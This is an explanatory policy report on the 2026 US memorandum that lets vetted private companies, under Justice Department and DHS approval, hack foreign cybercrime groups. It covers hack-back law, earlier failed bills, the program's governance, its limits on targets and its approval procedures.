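# The US program to enlist private companies in hacking foreign cybercriminals

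## What is the program, and how did US policy arrive at it?

On 12 August 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security presidential memorandum creating a program that lets private US companies, under federal direction, break into the computer systems of foreign cybercrime groups to spy on the groups or disrupt them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on 15 October that the administration was moving to staff the program's leadership, but that it was still undecided how the government would pay the companies and what would protect them.

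The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the program under the National Coordination Center (NCC), a federal law enforcement coordination body. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), oversee it. A company that passes vetting and signs a contract with either department becomes a "participating company" and may act only after the executive directors approve the operation in writing. Trump's stated reason for the program is that American firms have great technical ability that the government has used too little against criminals. As recently as March 2026, the government had not directed private firms to carry out intrusions on its behalf, according to Nextgov/FCW's *National cyber director doesn’t envision industry doing offensive hacking* (2026).

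### Offensive operations and the people who conduct them

Most cybersecurity work takes place on the defender's own network, where a company watches its traffic, blocks what looks malicious and repairs what an intruder has damaged. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) distinguishes this work from offensive cyber operations, which typically take place on someone else's network. The Defense Department's usage is similar. It generally counts any operation outside the networks that the government and its partners protect as offensive, whether or not anyone intends physical effects, according to *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. An operation can therefore be offensive even when its purpose is wholly defensive, such as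 disabling a ransomware gang's server before the gang uses it.

The memorandum covers two types of operation. A surveillance operation collects information through covert, unauthorized access to a system. An effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. Surveillance often prepares for an effects operation, because an operator has to know how a criminal network is structured before dismantling it.

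In the United States, hacking foreign adversaries has been government work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, all have legal authority to do it. In April 2026, for example, the FBI covertly sent shutdown commands to thousands of routers that Russian state-backed hackers had taken over in organizations around the world, which cut the hackers off. The FBI needed a court's authorization for this, as Defense One's *US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate* notes, although some of the most sensitive intelligence operations do not rely on an ordinary warrant.

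Companies already sell these agencies specialized hacking toolkits and threat intelligence, which is information about who the attackers are and how they work. Rob Joyce, a venture investor and former NSA cybersecurity director, told Defense One that the government also wants to buy vulnerability scanning, exploits (code that uses a software flaw to get into a system) and digital infrastructure that hides where a covert operation comes from. Private firms also help the FBI disrupt hackers by reporting attacks. Brett Leatherman, who heads the bureau's cyber division, said in March that every one of its joint operations against foreign hackers happens because a victim came forward.

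Until now, companies have not carried out the intrusions themselves. Defense One compares them to a contractor that builds a missile, while the government decides whether to fire it and is responsible for the consequences. This practice rests on a legal doctrine that bars agencies from handing "inherently governmental" functions to contractors. WilmerHale reports that agencies have interpreted the doctrine cautiously in this field and have sharply limited contractors' roles in operations that might have real-world effects or harm third parties. The line between the contractors' role and the government's has blurred somewhat as more operations have moved inside adversaries' networks to prepare for later action.

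### Why hacking back is a crime

A company that has suffered a cyberattack might want to break into the attacker's systems, or hire a firm to do so, without involving the government. This is usually called "hack back." The main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal federal law against hacking.

The CFAA's two most relevant provisions forbid intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and knowingly sending code or commands that intentionally cause unauthorized damage to a "protected computer". That term covers essentially any device connected to the internet, and damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or of a system. Suppose a manufacturer finds its stolen designs on a server that the thieves control. If its engineers guess the password and log in, they have accessed the server without authorization, even though thieves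 operate it. If they then knock the server offline, they have also caused damage. WilmerHale concludes that the CFAA and the federal law protecting electronic communications together amount to a blanket ban on most such tactics, including those used in self-defense. Even if prosecutors decline to bring charges, the CFAA lets injured parties sue.

Beacons are a legal grey area. A beacon is hidden code that a company plants in its own files so that they signal their location if somebody steals them. The code then runs on the thief's network and sends data back from there. Cooper and colleagues think that this transmission could count as unauthorized, though defenders of the technique might answer that the thief consented by taking the files. One practitioner says in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* that a beacon that damages the machine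 it lands on looks much more like traditional hack back. A 2015 statute on sharing cyber threat information explicitly lets companies run some defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with consent, but it excludes measures that break into or substantially harm anyone else's.

The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has decided whether the exemption also covers a company working for such an agency, but the program relies on the assumption that it can.

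### The bills that failed

Calls to loosen the ban peaked around 2014, when officials and executives warned that foreign hackers were stealing American intellectual property on an enormous scale. According to *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, the Obama administration's Justice Department even identified an approval process for hack back, but companies were afraid to use it.

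The idea then reached Congress. In October 2017 Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017) to amend the CFAA. As evidence that law enforcement could not keep up, the bill's findings cite the Justice Department's prosecution of only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. The bill would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defense to criminal prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to establish who was responsible, disrupt continuing activity against their own networks, or watch the attacker's behavior to improve their defenses. A separate clause would have legalized beacons, provided they destroyed nothing and opened no back door.

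The defense would not cover a victim who intentionally destroyed other people's data on someone else's machine, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, or intentionally broke into an "intermediary" computer, meaning an innocent third party's machine that the attacker was using as a relay. Americans whom the victim hacked could still sue. The defense would expire after two years.

The bill gave the government only a small role, however. The victim had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for it to acknowledge receipt, but did not need the FBI's approval. A victim could also seek the bureau's opinion through a voluntary advance review, and the FBI could decide which requests to take first.

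Critics worried about this lack of control. A company might misidentify its attacker, damage an innocent party's systems or provoke a foreign government before anyone in Washington had a chance to stop it. Cooper and colleagues recall that officials at the NSA and the Justice Department were also somewhat skeptical about the value of involving private actors. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017). Graves reintroduced the same text in June 2019 with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, arguing that technology had outpaced the law, The Washington Times (2019) reported. The new bill had 17 cosponsors, up from 9, but Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) noted that none of its backers sat on the Judiciary Committee, which had to consider it. It also died in committee, according to LegiScan's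 *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019).

### From privateers to a strategy

The idea later returned in a different form, in which the government would choose companies to hack for it. Officials in Joe Biden's White House discussed contracting out offensive operations but did not settle on a policy. In 2025, according to Defense One (2025), Trump administration officials and industry partners discussed whether the contracts that once deputized private ships as privateers could inspire a way to authorize companies to hack China. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill that would let the president issue such commissions, known as letters of marque and reprisal, against people involved in cybercrime. The bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs.

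The first sign that any of this might become policy came on 12 December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that the White House planned to enlist private businesses against both criminal and state-sponsored hackers, citing people who had seen a draft of the new national cyber strategy. According to a fuller version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), officials increasingly believed that the country lacked the capacity to fight so many hostile groups, and that companies could take on some of the work, leaving the military and the intelligence agencies to do what only they can. Congress had by then set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations. The draft gave few details of what companies would do, and Bloomberg's sources expected an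 executive order to provide them, perhaps followed by legislation.

The White House published the final strategy, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Its one sentence on the subject promises to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks. Readers disagreed about what this meant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) likened it to the old hack-back debate and took it to suggest that companies would engage hackers directly and independently. WilmerHale read it as an invitation to work with the government, not a license to act alone. Cooper and colleagues noted that the strategy authorized nothing, but still considered the offer of incentives a substantial shift. Any of these readings is possible because the sentence leaves unclear on whose authority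 companies would disrupt the networks.

The same day, Trump signed a more concrete document, Executive Order 14390, published by the White House as *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026). It concerns online fraud, extortion and scam centers, to which American consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion in 2024, according to the administration. The order gave several departments 120 days to send the president an action plan naming the criminal organizations responsible and proposing ways to dismantle them. The plan had to create an operational cell inside the NCC to coordinate federal efforts and involve the private sector "as appropriate". It also had to describe how the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would use commercial firms' technical capabilities, intelligence and insights to track and disrupt criminals. These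 clauses seem to mean that companies would provide tools and information for operations carried out by the government.

### What Cairncross ruled out, and what Trump signed

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, explained the policy the same way at a summit of Auburn University's McCrary Institute on 17 March, eleven days after the strategy came out. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*, he wanted firms to "illuminate the battlefield from what they’re seeing" and to share what they learned so that the government could respond. He said he was not talking about "companies engaging in a cyber offensive campaign".

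Kevin Spease, president of the contractor ISSE Services, predicted to Defense One in April that the government would still contract for cyber operations "under carefully crafted contracts". He added that it depended on how you define such operations.

Spease was proved right within four months. The August memorandum allows companies to conduct both surveillance and effects operations, and the White House text acknowledges that surveillance operations involve entering systems without the owner's permission. This is consistent with what Cairncross said if he meant only that companies would not run their own campaigns, since every operation under the memorandum is on the government's behalf and under its supervision. But he described an arrangement in which companies supplied information and the government responded, and Nextgov/FCW understood him to be playing down private hacking on the government's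 behalf. The policy on such hacking changed between March and August.

The CFAA has not changed, and a company that retaliates on its own initiative runs the same legal risk as in 2017. Participating companies may continue any defensive work that was already legal. The program can be used only against criminal groups, although the strategy had implied that military and intelligence adversaries could also be targets.

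The memorandum also settles some of the questions that had long stalled the debate. In March the Congressional Research Service had listed open questions including who would vet the companies, who would approve the targets, what liability protection the companies would get and what part insurance would play. The memorandum at least outlines answers to the first two, but not to the last two. In an early assessment, *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, the Washington think tank CSIS judged that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeds.

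### Closer to contracting than to hack back

Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, argue that the program is closer to defense contracting than to the 2017 bill. The texts of the program and the bill support this view, since they differ mainly in who decides whether to carry out an operation.

| | Hack back under the 2017 bill | Usual contractor support | The program |
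|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks in | The victim, or someone acting at its direction | A government agency, often with contractors' tools | A participating company |
| Who decides | The victim | The agency | The executive directors |
| Government's role beforehand | The FBI acknowledges a notice | The agency plans and authorizes | The directors review each operation and give written approval and direction |
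| Target | The victim's own attacker | Any target within the agency's authority | Foreign cybercrime groups |
| Legal footing | A new defense to prosecution | The agency's own powers | Federal powers, exercised through a contractor |

The memorandum sets up a procurement relationship in which the government selects a firm, binds it by contract, directs its work and can drop it after an annual evaluation. It does not change the criminal law, whereas the 2017 bill would have changed it for anyone who met the bill's definition of a victim. *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, describes the program as giving new tools to federal law enforcement, with the private sector helping.

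The program also differs from ordinary contracting. Companies now carry out the operations themselves, though only on orders, a step that agencies' lawyers had been reluctant to let contractors take. Companies may also help choose the targets. The White House memorandum lets them sign commercial agreements with other businesses, receive the threat information those businesses collect in their ordinary work, and use it to propose operations to the NCC. A bank hit by ransomware could pass what it knows about the gang to a participating company, which could then draw up a plan to attack the gang's servers. The bank would have a way to retaliate that the law has never given it, though the two executive directors would decide whether to strike.

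## Who runs the program, and how far has it been set up?

Trump originally set up the NCC, which houses the program, for other work. It goes back to section 6(d) of Executive Order 14159, "Protecting the American People Against Invasion", which he signed on 20 January 2025. That order deals mainly with immigration enforcement, but it also led to the Homeland Security Task Force, a federal effort against cartels, foreign gangs and smuggling networks. The White House fact sheet places the NCC within this task force. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the White House designated the NCC an "operational command center" for homeland security efforts.

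The NCC's cybercrime role came later. The March 2026 order planned an operational cell for the NCC that would take the national lead in coordinating the response to cyber-enabled crime, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Under the August memorandum, the NCC, which existed to coordinate agencies, must also process contractors' plans for intrusions and track what the contractors do.

### Two directors of equal rank

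The attorney general designates one executive director and the secretary of homeland security designates the other. Under the White House memorandum, each director may approve operations by "personnel of their respective departments" after coordinating with the other. Neither outranks the other, and they must agree on the operating procedures. The published text contains no tie-breaker, so a serious disagreement would presumably go to the attorney general and the secretary, and then to the White House. Whether one director can proceed over the other's objection may depend on how the procedures define "coordination".

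A participating company's own staff seems likely to do the hacking, on a department's authority, because the memorandum defines these companies as firms that "will be authorized to conduct cyber operations". Paul Weiss, however, considers the wording unclear on whether companies would carry out the operations or only support government officials who lead them.

The NCC manages the program day to day. It receives companies' proposals for operations and reports on what they have done. Companies must tell it about commercial agreements with other businesses and government agencies, and must alert it immediately if an operation goes beyond what the directors approved. The NCC must then notify the Justice Department. Trump did not explain how the officials in charge of the NCC relate to the two directors, who oversee the program but whose power comes from their own departments.

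The Homeland Security Council, the president's cabinet-level forum on domestic security, is above the directors. They must coordinate with it on the operating procedures, including the standards for admitting companies. The published text gives the council no role in approving individual operations, so the White House can shape the rules through it without having to consider every target.

Cooper and Chertoff read this structure as a sign that the program will focus on law enforcement. The NSA and Cyber Command, which have far more experience hacking foreign networks, do not run it, although the procedures must include ways to keep its operations from interfering with those of the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum also describes the program's operations as part of those "carried out by Federal law enforcement".

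That phrase may also indicate which part of DHS will be involved. The department's best-known cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defends networks and has no police powers. The Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations, which investigate financial and cross-border crime, would fit the phrase better. CISA would also have few people to spare. It had lost a significant share of its workforce over the previous year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026), and in June its acting director was trying to hire a few hundred staff.

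### Deadlines and progress

Trump gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish the operating procedures. The White House memorandum lists fourteen requirements for them. For example, the procedures must set minimum standards for a company's technical skill, track record, building security and staff vetting, while keeping the program open to small specialist firms as well as large ones. They must also include templates for identifying targets and planning operations, and set out how the program will check its plans with the State, Treasury, War and Justice departments, federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, any of which might have its own interest in a gang's servers. Some of these rules must conform to a classified annex.

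On 9 September, four weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, the Justice Department was still working through the rules for companies' participation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*). Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, told reporters that day that the department was "working on understanding the lanes in the road". According to Cybersecurity Dive, he was referring to how the new authorities apply to industry as opposed to law enforcement. He thought it was too early to predict the program's effect.

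On 15 October, four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was moving to staff the program's leadership and was "laying groundwork" to enlist companies. The memorandum creates only two leadership posts, the executive directorships, so the administration was probably trying to fill those, and perhaps the jobs under them. It is unclear whom the attorney general and the secretary have chosen.

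The report suggests that the procedures were late, because the directors are responsible for establishing them. But other officials could have drafted the procedures over the summer, or the departments could have appointed acting directors who signed them on time.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far the program has been set up. Paul Weiss advised interested companies to watch for the procedures to be published by 11 October, but the memorandum requires the directors to "establish" them, not to publish them. Some of the rules follow a classified annex, so the government may show them only to companies it is already considering.

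Almost everything else depends on the procedures. The directors may approve only operations that comply with them, so no operation can take place before the procedures are finished. In practice contracts have to wait too, since the procedures contain the standards that companies must meet. A department then has to find, vet and sign a company, which has to propose an operation and get it approved. Even if the directors finished the procedures soon after 15 October, completing all these steps by early December would have been unusually fast for a new government program, so it is unlikely that a company had carried out an operation by then, though a secret one is possible. A public request for bids would be a clear sign that the program had moved beyond planning, but agencies can skip public notice for classified work.

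| Step | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the two executive directors | None | Staffing in progress on 15 October; names unclear |
| Establish the operating procedures | 11 October 2026 | Completion unconfirmed |
| Sign the first company | None | Unconfirmed |
| Approve the first operation | None; only after the procedures exist | Unconfirmed, and unlikely |
| Submit the first status report | 8 February 2027, then every year | Not yet due |
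| Evaluate each participating company | At least once a year | Applies once a company has joined |

The directors must send the status report to the White House homeland security adviser and the national cyber director, who is also a White House official. The memorandum does not require them to send it to Congress or publish it. If the directors started after mid-October, they will have had less than four months in their posts when the first report is due, so it may describe little more than preparations.

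### The FBI's plans for industry

The FBI, part of the Justice Department, has long led the government's work against criminal hackers, but the memorandum does not name a role for it. On 9 September the bureau released its own cyber strategy. The Record's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* describes it as the first the FBI has made public, a 17-page document with no classified annex. Leatherman told reporters that it builds on the August memorandum and on the national strategy and the order on cybercrime from March.

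The strategy's main aim is to disrupt hackers more often. The FBI had carried out 50 "sequenced operations" since the start of 2025, including one with Microsoft against the infrastructure of the Lumma malware. In these operations, several agencies or partners act in a planned order, so one might gain access to a gang's servers before another seizes its cryptocurrency. Leatherman said the FBI would no longer wait for the large joint operations that happen about half a dozen times a year, and would carry out many more operations "of consequence" at a steady pace.

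The FBI uses what it calls a "best athlete" model for these operations, in which the partner with the strongest legal authority, access or capability leads each phase. The bureau counts industry among its partners, so a participating company with access to a gang's network could in principle lead the phase in which that access mattered most, if the directors had approved the operation. Leatherman wanted industry to be "an operational partner in this fight" and not only to exchange intelligence with the FBI.

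The strategy's specific plans for companies are much more modest. FBI field offices are to build relationships with local businesses before a crisis. The bureau will continue to work through InfraGard, its network for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and through two alliances that share threat information, one of them for defense contractors. It also plans to expand three programs for executives, including an academy that brings companies' security chiefs to FBI headquarters. These measures might help the FBI learn about attacks sooner, but none involves companies in hacking. The chapter on partnerships mentions neither the August program nor the NCC. Perhaps the bureau did not want to commit itself while the Justice Department was still working out the rules.

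The FBI will also continue to do its own hacking. In its strategy, it promises to develop its program for computer network operations, which gives investigators lawfully authorized tools to monitor and disrupt hackers remotely when ordinary methods will not work. Either FBI staff or a company under contract to the Justice Department could therefore carry out some operations, and the strategy contains no rule for choosing between them. In September the FBI had not yet written a plan to implement the strategy, and Leatherman told reporters there was no deadline for writing one.

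It is also unclear how the two efforts will avoid interfering with each other. To prevent conflicts between operations, the FBI relies on the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which it leads and which has more than 30 member agencies. The NCC's program must have its own arrangements. Suppose FBI agents are watching a ransomware gang's server to learn who its members are, and a company working for DHS proposes to knock the same server offline. If the company goes ahead and nobody has checked with the agents, the gang will move elsewhere and the FBI will lose track of it. Experts have warned that uncoordinated attacks could disrupt the bureau's monitoring in this way, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Justice Department's executive director would be well placed to prevent this, but only with up-to-date knowledge of the FBI's cases. The two systems could work well together if the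 joint task force checked the NCC's proposals, but neither the strategy nor the memorandum provides for this.

Leatherman stressed that the Justice Department and DHS would approve and closely supervise private hacking, and that companies would not choose and attack targets on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The program might also affect the flow of information to the FBI. Leatherman said companies had become less willing over the past few years to share information with the bureau, partly because they doubt it can help them and partly because they fear it will pass their reports on to regulators. Participating companies' agreements with other businesses could bring in information from victims who would never have called the FBI. They could also lead some victims to deal with a contractor instead of reporting the crime, so the bureau would learn about it later or only through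 the NCC. Early reports are useful to the FBI because it uses evidence from one victim to warn others and plan further operations.

### A new head for the White House cyber office

In March, Cairncross said he was not talking about companies waging an offensive campaign, but he later became a public advocate of the program. In late September, he argued that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). On 19 November, Geller reported that Cairncross was leaving the government and that, once a close ally of the president, he had lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*).

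In June several people told Nextgov/FCW that morale in his office had fallen significantly and that some staff were thinking of leaving. They attributed this partly to concerns in government and industry about how the office was handling the effects of AI on cybersecurity. These accounts are about AI policy, and nothing in them connects his departure to the hacking program.

Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, is to run the White House cyber office for now and will keep his existing work on intelligence and AI. Kirsten Davies is in line to become the next national cyber director if the Senate approves (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

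The change does not alter the chain of command. Under the memorandum, the national cyber director does not choose the executive directors, approve operations or sign contracts with companies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security could have filled the two posts, and the directors could have finished the procedures, whoever led the White House office. The president's instructions to them remain in force.

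The national cyber director can still influence the program as an adviser to the president and a recipient of the status report. Companies are waiting for answers on pay and legal protection, some of which may require agreement between several departments or a request to Congress. A director with the president's confidence could press for these steps. Clayton has other jobs and may hold this one only briefly, while Davies would need time to settle in. Either could be director when the first report arrives in February, depending on how quickly the Senate acts.

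Clayton may have more influence over individual operations through his intelligence job. The program must check its plans with the intelligence agencies, which may object that an attack would expose their own access to a network. It also must not target a criminal group if there is "clear intelligence" that the group belongs to a foreign government or operates wholly under its direction. Much of that intelligence would come from the agencies Clayton oversees.

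## What may companies do, to whom, and who must approve it?

A participating company may spy on a foreign cybercrime group's systems or disrupt them. The White House fact sheet calls these operations "limited", but the definitions are broad, and most of the limits come from the approval process. An effects operation can destroy data or whole networks. It can also affect industrial control systems, such as those that run machinery in factories and power plants.

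### Where spying shades into disruption

A single operation can count as both surveillance and an effects operation. Surveillance requires that the company mainly want information and intend to remain undetected, while an effects operation is defined by its result.

The White House memorandum deals with part of this overlap by allowing surveillance to include steps that are "essential and inherent" to collecting the information, including manipulation or temporary disruption, as long as the company does not intend to cause physical effects or make infrastructure less usable. If a gang's server stalls for a few seconds as the company enters it, the operation is still surveillance. But shutting the server down for a day so that the gang will switch to one that is easier to watch is an effects operation, even if the company only wants information.

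Accidents are harder to classify. A company might crash a server it meant only to watch, so that an operation intended as surveillance causes a disruption. Both types need written approval from the same two directors, so the classification doesn't change who approves the operation, but it does affect what the company may do. If the directors approved only surveillance, a serious crash probably exceeds the approval, and the company must stop and report it.

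Much of this wording seems to come from Presidential Policy Directive 20, the *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* that President Barack Obama issued in 2012. Its definition of "cyber collection" closely matches Trump's definition of surveillance. But Obama's version included steps that enable spying "even if they create cyber effects", so Trump's is somewhat narrower.

Trump's August memorandum is looser on effects operations than Directive 20. The directive distinguished defensive operations, which respond to an imminent threat or a continuing attack, from offensive ones. Agencies were generally to reserve defensive operations for cases that ordinary network defense or law enforcement could not handle in time, and to use the least intrusive method feasible. The memorandum does not make this distinction or require milder measures first, so a company may propose to disrupt a gang that is not attacking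 anyone at the time.

### Who counts as a target

Under the White House memorandum, companies may act only against a "foreign group" that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, their government or wider US interests. The group must not be an arm of a foreign state. The definition sets no minimum size or amount of harm, so both a few fraudsters and a large ransomware gang could qualify. A hacker who works alone seems to fall outside the definition.

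The memorandum also does not define "cyber-enabled crime". The fact sheet only gives examples: ransomware, phishing, financial fraud, impersonation scams and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). At a webinar summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, criticized the lack of clear limits. When asked whether companies could spy on foreign groups that try to influence US politics, he could not rule it out but hoped that existing law would forbid it.

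CSIS expects the program to cover Mexican cartels, which use spyware and cryptocurrency and are among the groups the administration considers transnational criminal organizations. A cartel would qualify if it committed cyber-enabled crime against Americans. Drug smuggling alone would not qualify it, unless officials took "cyber-enabled" to mean any crime that involves a computer.

The definition excludes a group that is an "institutional part" of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. A gang that receives money from a state, or sometimes takes orders from one, can still be a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) also reads the definition as broad enough to include criminals with state support. CSIS overstates this exclusion when it says the memorandum forbids action against state-associated groups in general.

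Officials must also assume that a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Without this presumption, they would have to establish that a gang was not secretly working for a government. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) points out that this may take detailed intelligence that is hard to collect. CSIS warns that distinguishing criminals from state hackers could take months, by which time the chance to act might have passed. The presumption should shorten the wait, because the directors can approve an operation while some doubt remains.

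The law firm Steptoe says in a client alert that the presumption in theory widens the pool of targets. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that this is deliberate, and that the administration wants to disrupt criminal groups that serve as proxies for foreign states. But the presumption also resolves doubtful cases in favor of an attack, so a company could end up attacking a government's own hackers.

The memorandum does not explain how strong intelligence must be to count as "clear". The presumption covers only a group's ties to a government, so the directors cannot use it to assume that the group committed a crime or that a particular server belongs to the group. The published text also does not answer questions from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law about how confident officials must be that a target is what it appears to be, and what they should do if they do not know where a system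 is or if the criminals share it with legitimate users.

CSIS recommends that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it with participating companies. With the list, companies would avoid preparing proposals against groups that turn out to be off limits. But gangs often break up and re-form under new names, so officials would have to keep updating it. They would also still have to check who was using each server.

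### Operations the directors may not approve

The directors may not approve an operation with a critical outcome, meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) treats this as a ban on all such operations in the program. Cooper and Chertoff are less sure, because the memorandum does not state whether anyone else may approve them.

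The wording of the ban supports their caution. It gives the directors delegated authority to approve operations, "except that they may not approve" those with critical outcomes. Such an exception would normally leave the power with whoever delegated it, so the president or a cabinet member might still be able to approve these operations. But Trump could have named a higher official to approve them, and the published text does not name one. The program also relies on law enforcement powers, which seem a poor basis for an armed attack.

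In either case, the ban covers only extreme harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists several lesser risks that the memorandum gives no way to assess, including major service outages, lost or exposed data, damage to systems the target does not control, and substantial economic harm. The ban also applies only when extreme harm is "likely", so the directors may approve an operation with a small chance of killing someone.

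Directive 20 set a lower threshold for presidential approval. Obama had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to the US economy or foreign policy. This applied even to law enforcement operations, which Directive 20 exempted from many of its other rules. An operation likely to cause a diplomatic crisis without hurting anyone would have needed the president's approval in 2012, but the two directors can approve it under the program.

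### From threat information to an operation

The memorandum mostly lists what the operating procedures must contain, without ordering the steps. But it specifies that any necessary legal authorization comes before the directors' approval, which comes before any action. The most natural sequence begins with information about a threat.

Businesses and government agencies at every level, from federal to local and tribal, may supply this information. A city whose water system has been attacked could therefore ask a participating company to propose a response. Suppliers may lose control over how the information is used. The law firm Steptoe advises them to check whether their contracts and privacy obligations allow a participating company to use customer data in this way.

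The company then sends the NCC a proposal, which the memorandum calls an "operations package". The memorandum doesn't define the term, but Cooper and Chertoff think it probably means the targets and the plan for acting against them. The program's standard templates should make proposals easier for officials to compare. The templates will also determine how much evidence a company must provide and whether it must describe who else uses a server.

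Other agencies then check that the operation will not interfere with their own work, a step called deconfliction. CSIS thinks this is vital because a company could accidentally disrupt an intelligence, military or allied operation against the same gang. An agency may be unable to explain its objection without revealing a secret, so a company might learn only that it cannot proceed.

Officials must also decide whether the target qualifies and whether the operation would harm other government interests. The memorandum calls this step adjudication. An operation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a gang may clearly be criminal and independent, but attacking it might upset negotiations with the country where it is based.

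The procedures must require the Justice Department to review any operation that is directed at a US person or raises other issues under the Constitution, federal law or international law. The department has to ensure that the operation has any authorization it needs, from a court or elsewhere. "US person" includes citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. Because breaking into a server abroad can raise questions about the other country's sovereignty, the department may end up reviewing most proposals. Mayer Brown expects the government to write nonpublic procedures for handling these questions.

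Experts disagree about how well this protects Americans. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox told the Institute for Security and Technology webinar that the memorandum guards against targeting them by accident but not on purpose. Steptoe reads it as allowing operations that affect US persons once the Justice Department has confirmed the necessary authorizations, such as a warrant. The text fits Steptoe's reading better. As Kikta implies, it does not ban deliberate operations against Americans, but it does require a legal check first. Such an operation might target an American who belongs to a foreign gang.

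If the proposal passes all these checks, the directors review it and give the company written approval and direction. They must do so for every package, so a company cannot get a general license to pursue criminals. But the published text does not limit the size of a package, which could cover one server for a day or a gang's entire network for a year. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), advises companies to keep records of the approval for each activity.

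Like Paul Weiss, Mayer Brown doubts that companies will then carry out the operation themselves, and suggests that they might instead develop tools, propose targets and support government staff. But two of the rules make more sense if the company is doing the hacking: the directors must send their approval to the participating company, and the company must stop if its activity goes too far.

The wording of an approval could decide how much freedom the company has. If it names one server and the gang moves to another, the company needs new permission to follow. If it covers whatever servers the gang uses, the company can follow, but must judge whether the new server belongs to the gang. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks who will make such decisions when circumstances change quickly. Bailey thinks companies must follow the government's directions without discretion if they want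 legal protection, which favors narrow approvals and frequent requests for new ones.

During the operation, the company must keep the NCC fully informed of its actions. It must also report what it learns about the criminals and their effects on Americans, so surveillance may help investigators even if it leads to no attack.

### When an operation strays

A company must stop if it discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved. The memorandum's examples are unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system elsewhere that a US person controls. These are only examples, so targeting the wrong company's server in Brazil should also count.

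The company then has to "conduct minimization procedures" and immediately notify the NCC, which informs the Justice Department. In surveillance law, minimization usually means limiting how much information about Americans the government collects, keeps and shares. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) interprets the phrase more broadly, as taking steps to reduce the impact. After an effects operation, deleting copied files would protect the owner's privacy but would not repair a damaged server. The operating procedures would need to make clear which kind of minimization is required.

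Cooper and Chertoff note that it is unclear what the Justice Department would do with the report, or what remedies the affected Americans would have. The published text does not require anyone to notify those Americans. It also does not explain how a company can resume a suspended operation, though the company would presumably need a new or amended approval.

A company must also notify the NCC immediately if it discovers an imminent cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the United States, or if it reasonably believes that an approved operation "may result" in a critical outcome. The memorandum expressly orders a company to stop when an operation exceeds its approval, but not when one may result in a critical outcome. This is a strange gap, given that people's lives may be at risk, although a careful company would stop anyway and the directors could make this compulsory in the procedures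 or the contract.

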